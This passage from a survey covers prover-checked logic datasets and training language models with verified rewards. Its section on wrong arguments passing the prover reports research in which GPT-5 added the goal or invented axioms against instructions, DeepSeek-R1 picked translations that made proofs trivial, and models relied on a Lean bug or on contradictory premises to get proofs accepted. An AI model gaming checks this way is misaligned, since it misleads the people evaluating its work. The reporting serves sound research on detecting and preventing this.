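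The tool also needs a set of rules for each kind of text, because datasets differ in how they name things. Clark and Katz wrote the rules with a language model's help and tested them on examples from each dataset. The current rules cover only a limited part of English and don't recognize synonyms. Clark and Katz did not try the tool on FOLIO or ProverQA, whose sentences are much more varied, and it would probably abstain on many of them.

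A simpler option for a pipeline that starts from formulas is to have the program, not the language model, write the logical words. The program can add "or both" for ∨ and "but not both" for ⊕, and the model can write only the phrases in between. The English would be a little more repetitive, but this would have prevented both the Buster sentence and the Paola sentence.

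## Can a wrong argument still pass the prover?

A prover or proof checker accepts an argument when the formulas it receives have a proof. A wrong argument can pass if an added premise gives the answer away, if the premises contradict each other, or if the software has a bug. All of these can happen by accident, but they are more likely when a language model writes both the formulas and the proof, because the model can then get a proof accepted without reasoning correctly.

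Most of the evidence comes from the proof checker Lean. A small core program called the *kernel* checks each finished proof. Users can declare an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof and that later proofs may use.

### Models that write their own premises

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, on 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, another set of logic problems in English. The models had to write the premises as Lean axioms, state the goal as a theorem, and prove either the goal or its negation. If they could prove neither, they could answer Uncertain. Kim and colleagues define *formalization gaming* as an error in the formulas that makes possible a proof that faithful formulas would not allow, whether or not the model intends to cheat.

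Gaming was rare when the models wrote the formulas and the proof together. On FOLIO, 94% of each model's True and False answers were correct. Both models tended to answer Uncertain rather than force a proof. They gave that answer on about 43% of the problems, though only 34% have that label.

Kim and colleagues then told the models which answer to prove, True in one attempt and False in another. If the premises are consistent and the formulas are faithful to the text, at most one of the two attempts can succeed. Some prompts hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. On FOLIO, after some faulty problems were removed, GPT-5 proved both answers for four problems, always with the hint, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for none. On Multi-LogiEval, both attempts succeeded for 3 to 11 of the 100 problems, depending on the model and the prompt. This was partly because some questions are ambiguous.

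Claude Opus 4.5 examined 124 wrong True or False answers from these tests and attributed 29 to unfaithful formulas. Only two of the 29 had the goal among the axioms. With the hint, 35% of the wrong answers had unfaithful formulas, compared with 16% without it. These counts cover only wrong answers, so they exclude any case where a model added a convenient axiom and reached the right label. Kim and colleagues also sampled correct answers, but acknowledge that they may have missed some unfaithful formulas.

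The results changed when they split the work into two stages. In the first stage, the model wrote the axioms and the goal and left the proof blank. In the second, it received this file and had to return it with a proof, under instructions not to change the axioms or the goal. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 attempts (12%). Two of these involved faulty problems, and Claude sorted the other 105:

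| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The goal itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the premises don't state | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| A statement that made the axioms contradictory | 12 |
| Other errors | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly after failing to prove the statement without them. On 73 problems, it added axioms in some runs but not in others. The runs with added axioms took an average of 2.06 tries, compared with 1.31 for the others.

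DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in the second stage only twice. Its errors came earlier, in the translation. One FOLIO premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the goal is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule that connects Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated both sentences faithfully, could not prove the goal, and added the goal as an axiom, though it then answered Uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 used the same formula for both sentences, so the proof was trivial. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

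### What a comparison of the two stages can catch

A simple program can detect GPT-5's added axioms by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. A search for the goal among the axioms would find the 59 copies of it, and a consistency check would find the 12 contradictions, but neither would find the axioms that state invented facts or common knowledge.

DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations don't show up in such a comparison, because the formulas are wrong from the start and stay the same. The only way to find them is to compare the formulas with the English, which is as hard here as it is for ordinary translation errors. Claude missed the error in the Olympics example and another in which DeepSeek-R1 had turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of Claude's verdicts by hand and found that it had overlooked an error in six of them.

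Splitting the work into stages may not itself have caused GPT-5 to add axioms. The single-stage prompt included an example that ended in Uncertain, whereas the second-stage prompt asked for a valid proof and showed only a successful one. In the second stage, the model also could not go back and correct the formulas. A prompt that presented giving up as a normal outcome might have led to fewer added axioms.

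A language model can change the premises even when instructed to leave them alone. A pipeline can prevent this by storing the premises itself and accepting only the proof from the model. For problems whose answer is False, it also has to store the negated goal. In the experiment, GPT-5 negated the goal in 26 cases. Storing the premises prevents later additions but keeps any mistranslation already in them. ProverGen largely avoids the problem because a program writes its formulas and no language model has to prove anything.

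### Proofs from contradictory premises

Kim and colleagues removed eight FOLIO problems as faulty, seven of which had contradictory premises. In one problem, a premise is that James works in the lab, and another is that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. The models could prove both the goal and its negation, since inconsistent premises entail everything. A proof that relies on such a contradiction is valid but *vacuous*, meaning that the same contradiction could be used to prove any other goal.

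Vacuous proofs have also affected benchmarks for models that write mathematical proofs. In April 2025, DeepSeek released ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, along with its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In a thread titled *ProverBench* on the Lean community's chat server, Rute (2025) asked what quality control the set had gone through. Others in the thread soon found errors, and one of them, Alex Meiburg, estimated that about a third of the problems declare axioms.

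One problem is about a linear function T that turns a pair of integers into an integer, with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The file declares these two facts as axioms, but in a form that applies to every such linear function. The function that always returns 0 is linear, so the axioms imply that 0 = 3. A model could use this contradiction to prove any statement.

Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some problems in this way and so inflated its score. Another participant, Thomas Zhu, had found a case in an older benchmark, miniF2F. The problem contains the fourth root of 11, written as 11 to the power 1/4. Lean treated 1/4 as a division of whole numbers and rounded it down to 0. The premise therefore became 1 = 1/5, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 derived the answer from that.

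In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers for such faults on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in all. The checkers gave 4,833 warnings, and the paper classes 398 of these as proven faults. Half of the 398 are axioms in ProverBench. The checker flags every axiom a file declares, including some harmless ones, such as an axiom that states the result of part (a) of a problem for use in part (b). Another 79 of the 398 are theorems with a counterexample. Some problems count more than once because they appear in several versions.

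Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend banning axioms from problem files, which would prevent faults like the one with T. The theorem would then state the premises itself, in the form "if these premises are true, the goal is true". Lean can list the axioms that any proof depends on, so an added one would be easy to spot. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment the premises were axioms, so an invented axiom looked like any other premise.

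The ban does not help when the premises inside the theorem contradict each other. An early version of the benchmark CombiBench had a problem about an endless word that repeats every N letters, where N is the smallest number that works. The formal version required that no smaller number work, including 0. But shifting a word by 0 letters never changes it, so 0 always works. The premises were therefore contradictory without any axiom. The problem has since been corrected.

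Faulty statements can also lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B on 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written, and neither model solved any. After the problems were corrected, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak, however, lowered the models' scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so its overall score may look plausible even when many items are wrong.

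Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker for contradictory premises tries to derive a contradiction with a few quick methods. If it finds one, the premises are definitely inconsistent, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that they are consistent. For first-order puzzles, a model finder such as Mace4 can establish consistency, but they note that model finders are hard to adapt to Lean's richer logic.

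Even when the premises are consistent, the goal can be too easy to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how the AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. For puzzles, a pipeline can look for trivial goals by running the prover on each goal without any premises, and then with each premise alone. If the prover finds an unexpected proof, the problem is worth rereading.

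### Faults in the software around the proof

A pipeline also depends on code that most people never look at. With Prover9, faults can enter at several points:

| Part | Example of a fault | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that writes the input file | the name "william" becomes a variable, so a fact about William applies to everyone | comparing the formulas that the prover read with the stored ones |
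| Conversion into clauses | the program gives two different unknown people the same name | a proof checker that covers the conversion |
| Search for a proof | an inference rule draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | a proof checker |
| Code that reads the result | a timeout counts as "no proof" | storing the exit code, and requiring a printed proof for True and False |

The last row has an equivalent in Lean. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in one of its proof-search commands could make Lean report no errors for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three of the proofs that DeepSeek claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. One was on miniF2F and two were on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition. The evaluation counted them as proofs because Lean reported no errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues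 argue that models trained with rewards for accepted proofs will find and use any such gap.

### Checking a proof with another program

Provers are large programs. Vampire, for example, has about 200 inference rules, and its developers regularly find bugs in it. But a proof is much easier to check than to find, so if a prover writes out its steps in enough detail, a simpler program can verify them without anyone having to trust the prover's search.

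One way to check a proof is to turn each step into a small problem for a different prover. *Testing a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover* (2017) describes a Vampire option that does this. Suppose the premises are that Tom is a poet, that every poet is the same person as Ben, and that Ben is not a poet. Vampire first derives that Tom is Ben, then that Tom is not a poet, and then a contradiction. The second prover must confirm that each of these three steps follows. It may also have bugs, but it is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same step. Skolemization, which replaces "someone is a poet" with "c is a poet" for a new name c, needs separate treatment because the first statement does not entail the second.

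Another method is to use a small checker that doesn't search. In *Case Study*, Petković Komel, Rawson and Suda (2025) extended Vampire to write proofs for the checker Dedukti. Vampire solved 7,834 problems in this mode, only five fewer than without it, and Dedukti accepted every proof. The median check took 0.006 seconds and the longest about 43 minutes.

A user still has to trust Dedukti, the way the file encodes first-order logic, and the premises as Vampire read them. If "william" had become a variable, Dedukti would accept a correct proof about the wrong formulas. The translation also doesn't support every step yet. The file asserts the unsupported steps without proof and marks them with a warning, so the user has to trust those too. According to *Hammering Higher Order Set Theory* (2025), they include some of the steps that turn formulas into clauses.

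Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean on Vampire Proofs (Short Paper)*, translated Vampire's proofs into Lean, including the conversion into clauses:

| Form of the problem | Proofs found by Vampire | Verified in Lean | Timeouts | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in clauses | 3,860 | 3,785 (98%) | 53 | 22 |
| Ordinary formulas | 3,897 | 3,296 (85%) | 482 | 119 |

Most failures were timeouts, so a failed check doesn't mean the proof was wrong. A data generator that discards items that fail the check will mainly lose those with long proofs. Puzzles like ProverQA's are short enough that timeouts should be rare.

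Replaying proofs only helps with True and False items. For an Uncertain item, a checker can instead verify the two stored situations that establish the label.

### When the checker has bugs too

The Lean reference manual describes increasingly strict checks for finished proofs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, so they need the strictest of these checks.

| Check | What it establishes | What it still assumes |
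|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | the kernel accepted a proof of the theorem | the imported files are honest and declare no bad axioms |
| List of axioms | the proof has no gaps and uses no added axioms | the authors of the imported files are honest |
| Replay of the stored proof | the proof also passes when the kernel checks it afresh | nobody has tampered with the stored files in a sophisticated way |
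| Comparator, a separate tool | the theorem matches a trusted copy, and one or more checkers accept its proof | the trusted copy is right, the tool is secure, and no bug affects all the checkers used |

Comparator freezes the premises. The user writes the statement in advance, and the tool rejects a proof of anything else. It can also run a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. A June presentation from Lean (2026) lists several such checkers and notes that disagreements between them reveal bugs that no checker would catch alone.

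In the summer of 2026, several bugs tested these defences. On 22 July, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program get any statement accepted, but it did not affect comparator. Six days later, Lean 4.32.2 fixed a bug that did affect comparator. Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, also showed that a false proof could pass both the kernel and a recent version of nanoda by exploiting a different bug in each.

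Independent checkers therefore protect better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. A mistaken proof that one checker accepts because of a bug will rarely trigger an unrelated bug in another, but an attacker can search for an input that triggers both, and so can a model under strong pressure to get proofs accepted.

The August release notes for Lean 4.33.0 list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five affected comparator when users ran it without an external checker. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a fault outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text. The security company used it to get Lean's check marks for a nonsensical proof of the theorem.

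None of this makes ordinary Lean proofs suspect. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the bug Kumar discovered could be reached only by a program that sent definitions directly to the kernel. Lean's normal input route would have caught the error. A pipeline can reduce the risk further by limiting what a model may submit. For example, Xia and colleagues' checker accepts only lines of formulas with a named rule, which leaves few ways to trick it. But such a small language can express far fewer arguments than Lean.

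Small puzzles allow an even simpler second check. A short program can try every combination of attributes, such as the 256 in the Sawyer problem, without using inference rules. This tests all three labels and also reveals inconsistent premises, which no combination satisfies. The program should read the stored formulas with its own code, because an error in a converter shared with Prover9 would affect both checks.

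## Does training on prover-checked data make models reason better?

Researchers can use prover-checked problems to train language models as well as to test them. In *fine-tuning*, a model trains on problems with their solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own solutions, and a prover's checks can help determine which ones earn a reward. Both methods usually improve scores on problems like those in the training set. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the checking, because few experiments remove only the prover.

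### Fine-tuning on ProverGen's problems

Qi and colleagues generated 5,000 new problems at each of ProverQA's three levels. They expanded these to 50,000 items with variants, such as questions about single steps and Uncertain problems with a random goal, and drew 5,000 items from that pool to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on 5,000 items from ProofWriter and on FOLIO's 1,001 training items. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each test:

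| Training data | ProverQA easy | ProverQA medium | ProverQA hard | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 46.6 | 33.6 | 79.6 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| ProofWriter | 44.6 | 55.0 | 47.2 | 92.0 | 71.7 | 50.0 |
| FOLIO | 53.2 | 44.8 | 31.0 | 63.4 | 42.8 | 70.0 |
| ProverGen | 97.0 | 90.6 | 68.2 | 88.4 | 65.7 | 68.6 |

Training on ProverGen's data raised the model's scores by 21.4, 44.0 and 34.6 points on ProverQA's three difficulty levels, and by 8.8, 8.8 and 5.0 points on PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO. ProverGen's was the only training set that helped on every test. ProofWriter's data helped on PrOntoQA, whose sentences also come from templates, but lowered scores by 14 points on FOLIO and 31 on ProverQA's easy problems. FOLIO's data lowered scores on every test except FOLIO.

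The gain on FOLIO is the least certain. All of the paper's FOLIO scores are multiples of 1/140, which suggests a test set of 140 problems, so the 5-point gain is probably seven problems. A net gain of seven is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the fine-tuned model failed at most one problem that the original had solved. The scores on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter are consistent with larger tests of 500 and 600 problems, which would make those gains 44 and 53 problems.

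More data did not reliably help on FOLIO either. As Qi and colleagues enlarged the training set, scores kept rising on ProverQA, PrOntoQA and ProofWriter but went up and down on FOLIO, the only one of the four with sentences written by people. They settled on 5,000 items as a compromise.

The paper prints three FOLIO problems that the model got right only after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it answered Uncertain on two of them, although the premises settled the question. In one of these, the premises are that Robert Lewandowski left Bayern Munich and that players who leave a team no longer play for it. The original model concluded that he no longer plays for Bayern, but answered Uncertain because the premises didn't include his current team. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning better when to answer Uncertain.

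### Do the gains show that the data are good?

Qi and colleagues take the gains as a sign that their data are of high quality, and one result supports them. The fine-tuned model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 68% on the hard problems, while Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote ProverQA's English, scored 47%. The smaller model seems to have learned something from the labels and steps that the larger one could not have supplied by itself. Part of what it learned could be the dataset's usual wording, such as "but not necessarily both" for the exclusive or.

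The comparison with the other two training sets, FOLIO and ProofWriter, does little to show whether checking helps, because programs had produced or checked their labels too. The sets differ in their wording, the variety of their rules and their worked solutions (FOLIO has none). The amount of data may explain the difference in results for FOLIO, but not for ProofWriter, where training on all 45,290 items gave about the same results as training on 5,000.

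To isolate the prover's contribution, an experiment would need to train one model on problems with Prover9's labels and steps, and another on the same problems with labels and steps from a language model. Qi and colleagues did not train the second model. In their tests, Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, answered 70% of ProverQA's problems correctly, averaged over the three difficulty levels, so about 30% of its labels would probably have been wrong. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, and the prover might then add little to the training, though it would still be needed to guarantee that the labels are correct.

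### LogicReward, the closest comparison

None of the other training experiments described here has exactly this control. Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025) came closest in *LogicReward*, where they kept the source problems fixed and changed how they chose the solutions to train on.

GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B wrote eight solutions to each of about 6,000 problems from eight datasets, including ProverQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO. Half of a solution's score depends on whether its answer matches the stored label. The other half depends on how closely the premises cited in each step resemble those in the problem, and on whether the prover Isabelle accepts the inference. Before Isabelle can check a step, a language model has to add unstated assumptions, such as that a man who gives a speech is speaking in public, and translate the result into formulas. Llama 3.1 8B was then trained on the best solution to each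 problem, and on pairs that taught it to prefer the best solution to the worst.

Xu and colleagues repeated the training with three other ways of scoring solutions. The paper's averages do not match the eight test scores that they are meant to summarise, although the averages for some other models in the paper do, so the table gives both:

| Method of scoring solutions | Average in the paper | Mean of the eight scores |
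|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o's verdict | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| The model's confidence in its own words | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| A trained reward model | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| LogicReward | 71.4 | 68.9 |

LogicReward's recalculated mean was 1.5 points higher than the reward model's, not 5.4. The reward model, which uses no prover, scored higher on ProofWriter (59% against 48%) and ProverQA (62% against 60%), where a prover should have the clearest advantage. LogicReward had its largest lead on Multi-LogiEval, where it scored 79% and the reward model scored 67%.

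Other results in the paper give mixed evidence about how much the prover helps. When Xu and colleagues removed Isabelle's verdict from the score, the reported average fell from 71.4% to 62.5%, which suggests that the prover contributed a great deal. But when they instead removed the stored answers from every method, LogicReward scored 64.3%, about one point more than the 63.3% for the model's confidence, a signal that involves no checking.

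Translation probably explains part of this. Even with the added assumptions, only 39.5% of the translations were well formed. Isabelle could not check the rest, so LogicReward used the model's confidence instead. Feeding Isabelle's error messages back to the language model raised the well-formed share to 72.6%, but Isabelle still accepted only about half of the inferences.

### VeriLogic: a path for each answer

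A prover can also check a model's attempts during training, instead of choosing among finished solutions. Most studies of this kind use GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely.

VeriLogic, the method of ZeLiang Chen and colleagues, splits each response into three paths, one for each possible answer. One of its problems is about Elian, who is sophisticated and appreciates culture. Anyone who appreciates culture travels extensively, and anyone who does that becomes experienced. If Elian is experienced, he cannot be sophisticated and also lack refinement. He either lacks refinement or has good taste, and he cannot have both good taste and bad taste. The question is whether he has bad taste. A good response goes as follows:

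1. The path for True looks for a proof that Elian has bad taste, and reports that there is none.
2. The path for False proves in Lean that he does not. He is experienced and sophisticated, so he does not lack refinement. He therefore has good taste, which rules out bad taste.
3. The path for Unknown considers whether the premises leave the question open, and reports that they do not.
4. The model compares the three paths and answers False.

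The response gets a reward for the right answer and the right format. Each path also gets one reward for a correct verdict and another for consistency with the final answer and the result of any proof. The paths for True and False can get a third if Lean accepts their proof, but the path for Unknown has no proof to check. If the right answer is True and the model gives it with a broken proof, the path for True is rewarded for its verdict but not for its proof or its consistency. Each path's rewards affect only the text of that path.

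During testing, the trained model can use Lean again. If Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error message and has up to three more attempts.

With all of this in place, Qwen3-8B averaged 96.5% on six datasets. Chen and colleagues also measured what the parts contribute:

| Set-up | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems, no training | 80.70% | |
| Problems formalized in Lean, no training | 90.00% | +9.30 |
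| Training with random rewards | 91.94% | +1.94 |
| Training with rewards for answer and format | 92.70% | +0.76 |
| Training with separate rewards for each path as well | 93.67% | +0.97 |
| Lean's error messages and further attempts at test time | 96.53% | +2.86 |

More than half of the total improvement comes from giving the model formalized problems, before any training. A language model wrote the formulas, and the stored answers helped filter them. A True or False problem stayed in the test set only if Lean had accepted a proof of its stored answer. This removed translations that had lost a fact needed for the proof, but the same filter can't be used on a new problem, which has no stored answer.

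The random rewards were numbers between 0 and 1 unrelated to the response, so the model could not learn any logic from them. Accuracy with them was still within 0.76 points of accuracy with real rewards, a difference of about 13 questions in a test of 1,700, which could easily be chance. Separate rewards for each path, which include the results of Lean's proof checks, added another point. These rewards do affect training, since accuracy fell to 72.8% when Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards for the True and False paths. But Lean helped this model more by correcting proofs at test time than through its role in training.

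Weaker models gained more. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 56.5% to 67.4% and Qwen3-4B from 76.7% to 90.4%, while ordinary GRPO raised them to 61.1% and 81.0%. However, the VeriLogic models had Lean's help at test time, which the GRPO models did not. The random-reward control covers only Qwen3-8B. When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, VeriLogic's average lead over the best rival method was less than one point for all three.

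### Similar scores, sounder steps

The benefit is clearer in studies that measure more than whether the final answer is right. In PRoSFI, a method from Luoxin Chen and colleagues, the model writes each step in English, followed by a short record of the conclusion as a formula, the rule it used and the earlier lines it depends on. A prover then checks each record. The model gets 1 point if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but a step fails, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

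These short records replaced complete Lean proofs, which were too hard for a model with 7 billion parameters to write. Even after training, only 14% of its responses to ProverQA's hard problems earned the full reward, and the proofs that worked were mostly a single command telling Lean to simplify the problem.

The main comparison is with a model that trained on the same problems and was rewarded only for its answers and format. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model, judged whether each correct answer also had valid reasoning. "Extra" is a set of 128 harder problems:

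| Reward | Hard: correct | Hard: correct with valid reasoning | Extra: correct | Extra: correct with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and format | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

On the hard problems, accuracy rose by about one problem out of 64, but the share of responses with valid reasoning more than tripled. Rewarding answers alone had raised the untrained model's accuracy from 46% to 91%, but most of its reasoning was still faulty. It is easy to answer these problems correctly with faulty reasoning, because Chen and colleagues had removed those whose answer was Uncertain, so random guessing would be right half the time.

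The size of the difference depends on the judge, GPT-OSS, which may have graded PRoSFI's responses more leniently because steps that name their premises are easier to follow than free prose. The same pattern appears on Knights and Knaves, puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. On puzzles with eight people, one more than in training, accuracy rose from 94% to 97% and the share with valid reasoning rose from 48% to 81%.

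Zhang and colleagues tested the solver's contribution more directly by removing it from their own method. In the full version, a conclusion can support later steps only if a solver confirms that it follows from the lines the model cites, and only steps that the final answer depends on get credit for it. These are the results on ProverQA's hard problems:

| Model | Correct answers, without and with the solver's check | Steps that correctly apply the stated rule, without and with it |
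|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.9% → 44.9% | 11.7% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% → 92.6% | 57.7% → 90.2% |

The second measure resembles what the training rewards, so it was bound to improve somewhat. The weaker model also gave more correct answers, as the first measure shows.

The same study suggests that training on checked solutions alone may not be enough. Fine-tuning on ProverQA slightly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the dataset's problems, from 46.3% to 44.7%. Qi and colleagues had seen large gains, but on a different task, since the model now had to write a proof in a strict format. With the solver's rewards, it reached 54.0%.

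Accuracy can improve more on puzzles with many interlocking conditions. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) reports that, across four models, training with solver-checked steps beat the best answer-only training by up to 15.4 points on ZebraLogic's grid puzzles and 11.4 points on questions from law school admission tests. The method rewards a step only if it is valid, consistent with the earlier steps and not already implied by them, so a model cannot earn rewards by repeating itself.

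On simpler problems, a prover's checks seem to help mainly with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence predicts whether it is right. In *Logic-Verified GRPO*, a model with 3 billion parameters gained 8 to 10 points on FOLIO and PrOntoQA whether or not Z3 graded its steps. The main effect of Z3's grades was better calibration.

### Reward models trained on verified steps

Provers can also help train a model to judge reasoning that no prover can check. A *process reward model* is a language model that scores each step of a solution. Training one normally requires people to label thousands of steps, or another model to continue from each step many times to see how often it reaches the right answer. Human labeling is expensive, and the labels produced by repeated continuation are unreliable.

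Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, took their labels from provers instead. Their method is called FoVer but is unrelated to Pei and colleagues' system of the same name. Z3 checked steps in formal logic problems, and Isabelle checked steps in formal proofs about school mathematics. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as judges on the resulting 40,000 labelled steps, half of which were wrong.

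They then tested the judges on ordinary English. For each question, a model wrote seven solutions, and the judge picked the one whose weakest step had the highest score. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct, before and after the judge's training:

| Type of task | Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Qwen2.5 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Logic in English | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
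| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| General knowledge and reasoning, without mathematics | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |
| Three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |

The training carried over to English, but unevenly. Llama gained 6 to 8 points on two types of task unlike its training data and lost 2 on another. Qwen's gains were all below 3 points. Both improved more at finding mistakes in mathematical solutions that people had labelled step by step. On a measure where guessing scores 50 and a perfect score is 100, Llama rose from 67 to 77 and Qwen from 76 to 86.

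Kamoi and colleagues suggest that judges transfer well because they always answer "correct" or "incorrect", whether a step is in formulas or in English. A model that learns to write formal solutions, by contrast, has to change its whole way of writing when it returns to English. *VeriBound* (2026) points out that the original study offers no theory of why the judges transfer.

The training can also make a judge too strict. In one solution, a model rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which could not affect the answer. The judge's score for that step fell from 1.00 to 0.68 after training.

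This study is missing the same control as the ProverGen experiment. Kamoi and colleagues compared their judges with untrained models and with reward models that other groups had trained on different problems. They did not train a judge on the same 40,000 steps using labels from a language model, so the gains might come as much from practice at judging steps as from the accuracy of the labels.

### How far the gains reach beyond puzzles

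Much of the evidence for transfer comes from testing models on datasets similar to the ones they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on ProverQA, and its accuracy rose from 81% to 95% on ProofWriter but only from 89% to 91% on FOLIO. The FOLIO scores are consistent with a test of 51 problems with three attempts at each, in which case the gain would be three more correct answers out of 153. In their experiments, the model also receives every premise as a formula. They acknowledge that such benchmarks leave out much of ordinary language, including ambiguity and unstated background knowledge.

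Xu and colleagues went further afield. They tested their Llama model on BIG-Bench Hard, on mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and on everyday questions (CommonsenseQA), and compared it with a version whose training solutions they had chosen by the final answer alone:

| Test | Before training | Solutions chosen by answer alone | Solutions chosen by LogicReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.1 | 55.3 | 58.3 |
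| GSM8K | 79.4 | 81.8 | 82.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.5 | 62.4 | 64.1 |

Most of the improvement appeared without checking the steps, which added 3.0, 0.6 and 1.7 points. The training data also included ordinary questions about science and about pictures described in words, so the logic puzzles may not have caused even the 12-point gain on CommonsenseQA.

The form of the solutions may matter for transfer as much as their correctness. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* compares fine-tuning on English solutions with fine-tuning on three symbolic styles. Models trained on English solutions did better on unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning, while those trained on symbolic solutions produced more reliable individual steps. ProverGen's solutions are written in English but based on formulas, which may be one reason its training data helped on other datasets.

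All the models with detailed results here are small (at most 9 billion parameters), and accuracy gains tend to shrink as the starting model improves. On the same five tests, Kamoi and colleagues' verified step labels improved Llama 3.1 8B's choices by 5.5 points but the newer Qwen3 4B's by only 0.7. Training may still improve individual steps when it adds little accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' FOLIO test, accuracy barely changed, but the share of steps that passed the solver's check rose from 64% to 83%.
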